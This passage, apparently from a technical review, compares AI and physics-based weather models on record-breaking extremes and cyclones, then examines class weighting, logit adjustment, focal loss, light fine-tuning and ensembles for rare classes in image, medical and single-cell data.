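An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026), focused on the information contained in the forecasts. It turned single forecasts into probabilities based on the weather that tended to follow each forecast value. If forecasts of 36 °C are often followed by 40 °C, for example, the corrected forecast gives a substantial chance of breaking a 38 °C record. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rain at every lead time tested.

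That study measured what the forecasts could achieve, because it fitted the correction to the same 2020 forecasts it scored. It also used ERA5, the data GraphCast was trained on, as the truth in its main comparison. Still, it shows that a forecast can be too cool on every record day and remain useful to someone who knows how to interpret it. A moderation classifier with a badly chosen threshold has the same kind of fault.

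### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Forecasting centres already avoid relying on one run. The European centre also runs an ensemble of 50 physics forecasts, each with a slightly different starting state. If 15 of the 50 break the record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, and are trained to produce a good range of possibilities instead of a good average.

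The Brier score is a standard way to judge such probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. In the example, always forecasting a 30% chance of a record gives an average score of 0.21, while always forecasting 0% gives 0.30 and always forecasting 100% gives 0.70. Statisticians call a score "proper" if giving the true probability leads to the best expected score, as it does here.

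*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used proper scores to compare ensemble forecasts over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. It tested two learned systems from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of the earlier GenCast called WeatherGen. Records were again temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5, here calculated separately for each grid cell, month and hour of the day.

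They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble, since weather services rarely issue raw output. The correction uses forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how far off the ensemble's average usually is in each place, and how much too narrow its range is. It then replaces the 50 forecasts with a bell curve that has an adjusted centre and width. The second and fourth columns of the table are for three-day forecasts, and the third covers all lead times.

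| System | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% | 0.68 |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 1.39 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | About 1.05 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 1.03 |

In about four out of ten records, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics forecasts predicted. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, all the systems gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. By 36 hours ahead, every physics forecast was too low, while the learned ensembles still gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

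Statistical correction closed the gap in missed records but not in the Brier score, because the corrected ensemble forecast 39% more records than occurred (last column). It therefore missed few records but raised more false alarms. Like any measure that looks only at events that happened, the share of missed records ignores false alarms, which makes the corrected ensemble look better. WeatherNext 2 missed about as few records while forecasting close to the right number.

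At least for heat, this contradicts Zhang and colleagues' expectation that probabilistic models would also do worse than physics-based models on records. But not every record in the test was outside the range of the models' training data. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2's archived forecasts for 2022 come from a version trained on data up to 2021. That data might already include temperatures from 2018 to 2021 that beat the 1979–2017 maximum in the same place.

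### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against an estimate. Most use either ERA5 or the European centre's operational analysis, which is the estimate its forecasts start from. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. The two disagree most clearly in mountains and along coasts, where terrain detail matters.

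The main results above score forecasts against the operational analysis, on which Google DeepMind fine-tuned both learned systems. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5 instead, most of the learned systems' advantage disappeared, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records in three-day forecasts. An earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 in 2020 but did worst against the operational analysis. The results changed with the dataset because each learned model had learned the peculiarities of its own training data.

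Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, though both datasets make some use of station data. Against these readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Its advantage is therefore real but smaller than the 24% in the three-day comparison. About half of the station records were above every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a single station can be hotter than the average of the grid cell around it.

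The choice of reference data also affects the original study's results. In most comparisons, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the operational analysis. This is common practice, but it means the forecasts were not measured against the same data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of the study on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records in two-day forecasts, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the operational analysis was used. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models with either dataset. Together with the recall and precision figures for 2022, this makes the evidence that these older models are weak stronger for record wind than for record heat.

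### Cold, wind and larger margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four learned ensembles on cold and wind in 2022. They defined records by the years 1979 to 2021, which removes the problem of records that a model had already seen locally. To judge severity as well as occurrence, they added up the Brier score for every threshold z beyond the old record R. For heat, with p(z) as the forecast chance of exceeding z and o(z) as the outcome, this is

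$$\text{Score} = \int_R^{\infty} \big(p(z)-o(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

The table shows how much the learned systems reduced this score in two-day forecasts compared with the physics ensemble, using ERA5 as the truth. "Far beyond" means at least two local standard deviations past the old record. The ranges for heat and cold include GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast.

| Record type | Learned systems, from the old record | Learned systems, far beyond the record | Cases far beyond |
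|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% better | 55% to 62% better | 28 |
| Cold | 34% to 41% better | 20% to 42% better | 203 |
| Wind, without GenCast-mini | 16% to 19% better | Still better | 200 |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | 37% worse | 200 |

The learned systems' large gain for extreme heat came mainly from raising fewer false alarms, so it is weaker evidence against a cap than its size suggests. The physics ensemble forecast these extreme records about eight times as often as they occurred. Even with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is better at forecasting the records that do occur. The physics ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage because its climate differs slightly from that of ERA5, which was used to set the thresholds.

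Cold records give better evidence that learned models can predict conditions beyond those previously seen at a location. On cold records far beyond the old limit, WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics ensemble, with an average score of 0.38 compared with 0.74 (lower is better). However, the 203 cases may come from only a few cold spells.

The results for wind get worse at longer lead times. At ten days, WeatherNext 2 forecast extreme wind records about five times as often as they occurred, and its Brier score was 21% worse than the physics ensemble's. Learned models therefore do not always underestimate extremes.

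Both tests of learned ensembles cover a single year. Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells about 170 km wide at the equator, which are too coarse to show local peaks or gusts. The evidence on rain is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. The June study of corrected forecasts included it, but on a similarly coarse grid, so GraphCast's good result is little evidence of how well it would forecast a cloudburst over one town.

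### Training without strong cyclones

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble examples in a model's global training data. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the weather pattern behind it may have occurred elsewhere. Removing similar examples from the training data is a more direct way to test how their absence affects the model.

For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, and retrained it. According to Zhang and colleagues, FourCastNet was substantially better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included the strong ones.

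The cyclone experiment is stronger evidence about exposure than any of the comparisons on record-breaking weather, because it changed the training data of a single model. Kandpal and colleagues did the same with a language model and also found that removing examples reduced performance. The cyclone experiment used one older model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

Examples from other places may partly make up for missing local ones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented there. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the historical record. GraphCast predicted the rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to generalise in this way when similar extremes have occurred in other regions. One successful forecast is weak evidence, but it is consistent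 with the better results on local records.

### Forecasting hurricanes

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, show that a model can forecast one property of a rare event well and another badly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with the European physics ensemble on storms that reached hurricane strength. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 storms compared. The operational version of GenCast did so in 78%.

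Both learned models still underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times. Rarity may contribute, but another cause is that ERA5, the training data, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. The learned models' storms remained close to ERA5's in strength even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis. Training on more storms from ERA5 would repeat the error. The study included only storms that occurred, so it doesn't count forecasts of storms that never formed.

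Google DeepMind addressed this by adding better data about the rare events. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and expert records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The cyclone records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the weather data. At every step, the model predicts where cyclone centres are likely to be and each storm's maximum wind speed and size. It can therefore learn a storm's real strength even though the weather grid is too coarse to show it.

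On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics ensemble and 335 km for GenCast. Three days ahead, its error in wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a US physics model built for hurricanes. When the researchers, most of whom work for Google, removed the cyclone records from training, the position forecasts lost the equivalent of about six hours of lead time at long range. The added records helped, but they explain only part of the model's overall advantage of more than a day.

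The model also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The researchers scored models by dividing the number of correct forecasts by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. The best earlier models scored just under 0.3 and WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.5, so it still had one miss or false alarm for every correct forecast. Physics models remain useful for forecasting storm strength. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the US National Hurricane Center's usual combination of models improved position forecasts by 28% on average, but strength forecasts by only 6%.

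Alet and colleagues have run the model live since June 2025, and forecasters at the Hurricane Center have begun to use its output in their official forecasts. For 2025 storms in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the model again had substantially smaller position errors at every lead time. But an average over a season's storms is weak evidence of how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

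## How class weighting, light fine-tuning and ensembles affect rare classes

Expert records of past cyclones improved Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts, but developers often cannot get more examples of a rare class. They can instead change how a model learns from the examples they have, limit how much fine-tuning alters the model, or combine several models.

### Why ordinary training favours common classes

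A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each training example, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Training reduces the total loss over all examples, so a class with 990 examples has far more influence than one with 10.

Even a model that learned the probabilities perfectly would seldom choose the rare class. By Bayes' rule,

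$$P(\text{class}\mid\text{image}) \;\propto\; P(\text{class})\times P(\text{image}\mid\text{class})$$

Suppose 1% of skin lesions are malignant, and a photograph shows features that are ten times as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones. The odds of malignancy are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, so a model that picks the most probable class will answer "benign". Picking the most probable class minimizes errors overall, but it misses every malignant lesion whose features are less than 99 times as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones.

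Scarcity causes a separate problem, because a model with few examples of a class may not learn what that class looks like. Changing the loss can correct the bias towards common classes, but it can't supply missing information about the rare ones.

The simplest correction is class weighting, which several leading teams used in the food recall and chest X-ray contests. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can have little effect. A large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly. Its loss is then close to zero whatever the weights are, so the weights barely change the result.

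### Logit adjustment

Menon and colleagues revived an older idea, which is to correct the scores themselves. From each class's score sₖ they subtract the logarithm of πₖ, the class's share of the training data:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \big(s_k - \tau \ln \pi_k\big)$$

The strength of the correction, τ, is often set to 1. If two classes make up 99% and 1% of the data, this adds 0.01 to the common class's score and 4.61 to the rare one's, a shift of about 4.6 in favour of the rare class. The malignant class in the example trailed by 2.3 before the correction and leads by about 2.3 after it.

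For two classes, this amounts to lowering the threshold for the rare class from 50% to 1%. Under the rule for moderation thresholds, 1% is the right threshold if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The lower threshold reduces precision. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 lesions a 2% chance of being malignant, the adjusted model labels all of them malignant, and about 980 of those labels are wrong.

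Developers can also apply the correction during training. They add τ ln πₖ to each score when calculating the loss and leave it out when the model makes predictions. In networks trained from scratch, this reduced the average error per class from 53.1% to 48.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 38.7% to 33.6% on iNaturalist 2018, a set of photographs of 8,142 species.

How much accuracy common classes lose depends heavily on the data. The table shows accuracy for CLIP after light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the model. The photograph results come from *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023), and the chest X-ray results come from *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026).

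| Dataset | Loss | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Ordinary | 84.7% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| ImageNet-LT | Logit-adjusted | 79.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| Places-LT | Ordinary | 55.6% | 35.3% | 16.4% |
| Places-LT | Logit-adjusted | 50.6% | 50.8% | 40.5% |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 31.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Logit-adjusted | 15.6% | 35.6% | 11.3% |

On photographs, the correction lowered accuracy on common classes by 5 points and raised it on rare ones by 24 to 28. On X-rays, it halved accuracy on common findings, and overall accuracy fell from 39.7% to 19.7%. The X-ray test kept the natural mix of findings, whereas the two photograph tests have equal numbers of images per class. A balanced test misses much of the loss because it has relatively few images of common classes that the model could mislabel as rare.

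Chen and Su achieved a partial correction by averaging the scores of two classifiers, only one of which had the adjustment, and by combining information from two layers of the network. Accuracy on the X-rays was 33.5% for common findings, 16.8% for those of medium frequency and 6.1% for rare ones.

Combining two corrections for class imbalance can favor rare classes too much. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with sampling that draws every class equally often. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.4% on rare classes but fell from 62.4% to 48.7% on common ones, and overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

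### Focal loss

Focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples instead of rare classes. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for software that checks about 100,000 locations in an image, almost all of them background:

$$\text{Focal loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

With the exponent γ set to 2, an example keeps 1% of its usual loss when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, 25% when the probability is 0.5, and 81% when it is 0.1.

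Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at 100,000 background locations but only 0.1 at 10 real objects. Under the ordinary loss, the background accounts for about 98% of the total, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Under focal loss, the background's share is about 0.5%.

The focal loss formula doesn't include class size, so a difficult common class gets as much emphasis as a difficult rare one. Lin and colleagues got slightly better results when they added class weights. An example with a wrong label also keeps most of its weight, because the model gives that label a low probability.

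Focal loss has done little for rare classes in later tests on medical images. Chen and Su trained a small network from scratch on chest X-rays, skin lesions and blood cells. Switching from the ordinary loss to focal loss lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so common classes probably lost little accuracy. But accuracy averaged over classes also fell, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. One likely reason is that these datasets lack the kind of huge, easy background class that focal loss was designed for.

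### Why changing fewer parameters can protect rare classes

Fine-tuning a whole model can make it worse on rare classes than it was before any training on the task. Shi and colleagues compared several ways to adapt CLIP, training with logit adjustment. As before, common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones have fewer than 20.

| Method | ImageNet-LT, common | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, common | Places-LT, rare |
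|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.2% | 67.7% | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| New classifier only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 36.2% |
| Light, arbitrary parameters | 80.9% | 72.2% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| Light, small added modules | 81.3% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 50.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on common ImageNet-LT classes by 13 points but lowered it on rare ones by 14. Light fine-tuning kept nearly all of the gain on common classes and also improved accuracy on rare ones. Both methods were tested on the same classes, so class difficulty can't explain the difference between the two methods.

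Shi and colleagues traced the damage to the network's image vectors. When all of its roughly 86 million parameters can change, the network can place the vectors of a rare class's few training images close together without learning what those images have in common. The vectors of new images of that class are then further away, and the model gives the class too low a probability. Logit adjustment can't repair this, because it corrects for class sizes and assumes that new images of a class resemble the training ones.

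How many parameters are trained seems to matter more than which ones. Training a small, arbitrarily chosen fraction of the network's parameters worked almost as well as adding purpose-built modules, which had only about 0.6 million parameters on ImageNet-LT.

Shi and colleagues also started the classifier from CLIP's vectors for the class names instead of random numbers. This raised accuracy on rare classes by about 10 points on both datasets without lowering it on common classes. The names carry information that five or ten training images may lack.

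Freezing a model after full fine-tuning can also limit the damage. In *A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model*, Ma, Geng and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned all of CLIP, then froze it and trained one small layer on balanced samples. Their method reached 69.8% on rare ImageNet-LT classes. Shi and colleagues' method reached 71.5% in a comparable setup while changing less than a hundredth as many parameters.

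### Where light fine-tuning does less well

In newer tests, light fine-tuning again did better than full fine-tuning on rare classes, but it did worse on common ones. In *LT-Soups*, Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025) built 33 versions of CIFAR-100 that differed in how many classes were rare and how unequal the class sizes were. On average, light fine-tuning scored 76.4% on the smaller classes, compared with 70.2% for full fine-tuning, and 84.3% on common ones, compared with 87.0%. Light fine-tuning was the better choice when most classes were rare, and full fine-tuning was better when most were common.

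The same trade-off appears in real photographs of species. On iNaturalist 2018, light fine-tuning scored 81.1% on rare species and 72.4% on common ones, while full fine-tuning scored about 75% on both. *LIFT+* (2025), a follow-up to Shi and colleagues' method, reports 80.8% on rare species and 73.0% on common ones, so the trade-off remained. On Places-LT, however, *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) raised accuracy on rare classes to 53.8%, 2.9 points above the next best method, without lowering accuracy on common ones.

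How well light fine-tuning works also depends on how useful the pretraining is for the new task. On Chen and Su's chest X-rays, lightly tuned CLIP had an accuracy averaged over classes of 20.8%, compared with 24.6% for a small network trained from scratch, with logit adjustment used in both. On skin lesions, CLIP did better than the small network, with 72.4% compared with 65.9%. CLIP learned from web images, which probably include few X-rays, so evaluations in specialised fields need to compare it with a simple network trained on the task itself.

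None of these corrections removes the imbalance that comes from pretraining. Logit adjustment, for example, corrects only for the class shares in the labelled data. Chen and colleagues, whose ImageNet-LT tests of CLIP appear earlier, found that the pretraining imbalance persisted after fine-tuning and that rebalancing methods did little to improve the model's internal features.

### A benchmark on rare cell types

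Biologists identify a cell's type from which of its genes are active. Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, tested how the choice of loss function affects this task. They fine-tuned three models pretrained on gene-activity data (scGPT, scBERT and Geneformer) on three datasets with six loss functions, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of 162 training runs. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training cells.

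The table shows averages over the three models and three datasets. Class-balanced loss is a form of class weighting in which the weights level off for large classes. LDAM requires the model to separate rare classes by a wider margin.

| Loss | Macro-F1 | Recall, rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.720 | 63.9% |
| Class weighting | 0.747 | 69.8% |
| Class-balanced | 0.747 | 69.3% |
| LDAM | 0.743 | 67.9% |
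| Focal | 0.722 | 64.5% |
| Logit-adjusted | 0.705 | 69.4% |

Logit adjustment raised recall about as much as class weighting did, but its precision on rare types was the lowest of the six losses, and macro-F1 fell. Class weighting worked better here than one would expect from Menon and colleagues' argument, perhaps because fine-tuning stopped before the models had fitted every example. On common types, precision and recall varied by only 1 to 2 points across the losses.

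The averages hide very different results for individual cell types. In the multiple sclerosis dataset, ordinary training gave scGPT an F1 of 0.73 to 0.84 on microglia, the immune cells of the brain, but gave Geneformer and scBERT an F1 of 0 with every seed. The two weighted losses raised Geneformer's F1 to between 0.84 and 0.87. With scBERT, they gave at least 0.86 for two seeds and less than 0.40 for the third, so a single training run could have been misleading about this cell type.

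Two other types in that dataset, phagocytes and oligodendrocyte C, had only three training cells each. Dong and Zhong describe F1 on both types as near zero for every model and loss, although scGPT reached 0.33 on oligodendrocyte C with its best loss. Two simpler methods that used the raw gene data, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest (a vote of 300 decision trees), scored exactly 0 on both types, so the failure was not limited to pretrained models. Over all types, the random forest had a macro-F1 of 0.65, about the same as the pretrained models' average under ordinary training (0.66) but below their average with class weighting (0.72).

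The models probably failed on phagocytes because these cells are similar to other types as well as rare. Phagocytes digest other cells and so contain some of those cells' genetic material. All three models assigned 91% to 97% of the phagocytes they misclassified to the same two cell types, one of which is a likely source of that material.

Dong and Zhong argue that the losses left useful information unused. They trained a simple classifier on the models' vectors, and it reached an F1 of 0.18 to 0.47 on the two types, better than any of the six losses had achieved with the same model. But they trained it on part of the test set, which gave it about 27 oligodendrocyte C cells and 66 phagocytes instead of three of each. The result therefore supports collecting more examples at least as well as it supports their claim about the losses.

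Rare types with fewer training cells gained more from the best of the six losses, with a correlation of −0.77 between cell count and gain across 19 types. This excludes four types on which every loss did badly, and including them weakens the correlation to −0.53. Small types also tend to start with lower scores, so they have more room to improve. Still, another loss is easy to try, since none of them changed training time by more than 3.2%.

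### Voting and averaging

Many of the leading teams in the food recall contest used ensembles, which take more computation because developers have to train and run several models.

The simplest ensemble takes a majority vote. If three models are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, the vote is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Majority voting can improve accuracy on a common class, which each model usually gets right, while reducing it on a rare class that each model usually gets wrong. If three models make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. On a two-way choice, if each model is right only 40% of the time, the vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the vote of eleven is right about 25% of the time.

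Voting is less harmful when there are many possible answers, because the wrong votes may split among them. If three models are each right 40% of the time and never choose the same wrong answer, a vote that breaks ties at random is right about 50% of the time.

Averaging the models' probabilities keeps information that a vote discards. Suppose three models put the chance of a rare disease at 90%, 40% and 40%. The vote is two to one against the disease, but the average is 57%. If the probabilities are 30%, 20% and 10%, the vote is unanimously against it, but the average of 20% is well above the threshold a clinic might set for a further test. Averaging works less well if one model is badly overconfident, because its extreme probabilities can outweigh the others.

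Shi and colleagues used a form of ensembling that needs only one model and less computation. They showed the model several altered copies of each image and averaged the logarithms of its probabilities. Accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose by 1.9 points for rare classes and 1.1 for common ones. Averaging logarithms gives a very low probability more influence than ordinary averaging does. If the model gives a class 90%, 90% and 1% on three copies, and only one other class is possible, the ordinary average favours the first class, but the average of logarithms narrowly favours the other.

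### Which classes gain from an ensemble

*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) averaged the predictions of 20 image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in chance factors, such as starting parameters and the order of the training images. With ResNet18, a common network design, accuracy on the ten worst classes of CIFAR-100 rose from 49.7% to 59.1%, while accuracy on the ten best rose from 92.0% to 94.2%. The models disagreed more often on the worst classes, so averaging could change more predictions there.

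CIFAR-100 is balanced, so this result concerns difficult classes, not rare ones. It may also overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the ten worst classes from a single model's scores, and some of those classes probably scored badly only by chance.

A second test did involve a rare group. The task was to classify people in photographs as blond or dark-haired, and blond men made up only about 1% of the data. The ensemble raised accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%, and overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%.

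Majority voting probably could not have achieved this. A majority vote is right about an image only if at least half of the models are, so voting can at most double their average accuracy. If 9.4% was typical of the 20 models, the limit was 18.9%. Averaging probabilities can exceed that limit because a few confident correct predictions can outweigh many less confident wrong ones. Even so, the ensemble was wrong about nearly four in five people in this group.

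Developers can avoid running 20 models by averaging the models' parameters, instead of their predictions, into a single network. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared this method, called a model soup, with ordinary full fine-tuning. Accuracy on rare classes rose from 69.3% to 73.0% on a long-tailed CIFAR-100, but stayed at 20.0% on chest X-rays.

Their own version averages models trained on less imbalanced subsets of the data, then retrains the classifier on all of it. It reached 78.0% on the rare CIFAR-100 classes, compared with 77.1% for light fine-tuning, and 30.9% on the rare X-ray findings, compared with 25.5%. The X-ray result is uncertain because at most three of the 20 findings were in the rare group.

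### When models share the same errors

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, but language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
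|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for the developer. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. They also cite separate work by Goel and colleagues (2025) that reached a similar conclusion.

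Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models that both give the true answer also count as sharing an error if the answer key is wrong. This could contribute to the pattern among strong models, since faulty questions probably account for a larger share of their few recorded errors.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of voting. If three models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If they give identical answers on half of all questions and err independently on the rest, the vote is right 62.4% of the time.

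Kim and colleagues did not separate rare subjects from common ones, so the models' errors could overlap more or less on rare classes than they do overall. RareLens combined several models' diagnoses and did better on rare diseases than the best of those models, so their errors can't have been identical. But the three cell models mislabelled phagocytes as the same two types, so a vote among them would probably have repeated the mistake.

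Agreement between models is therefore a risky reason to skip human review. If a system sent HELM questions to a person only when an average pair of models disagreed, it would catch about 40% of the questions that both models got wrong.
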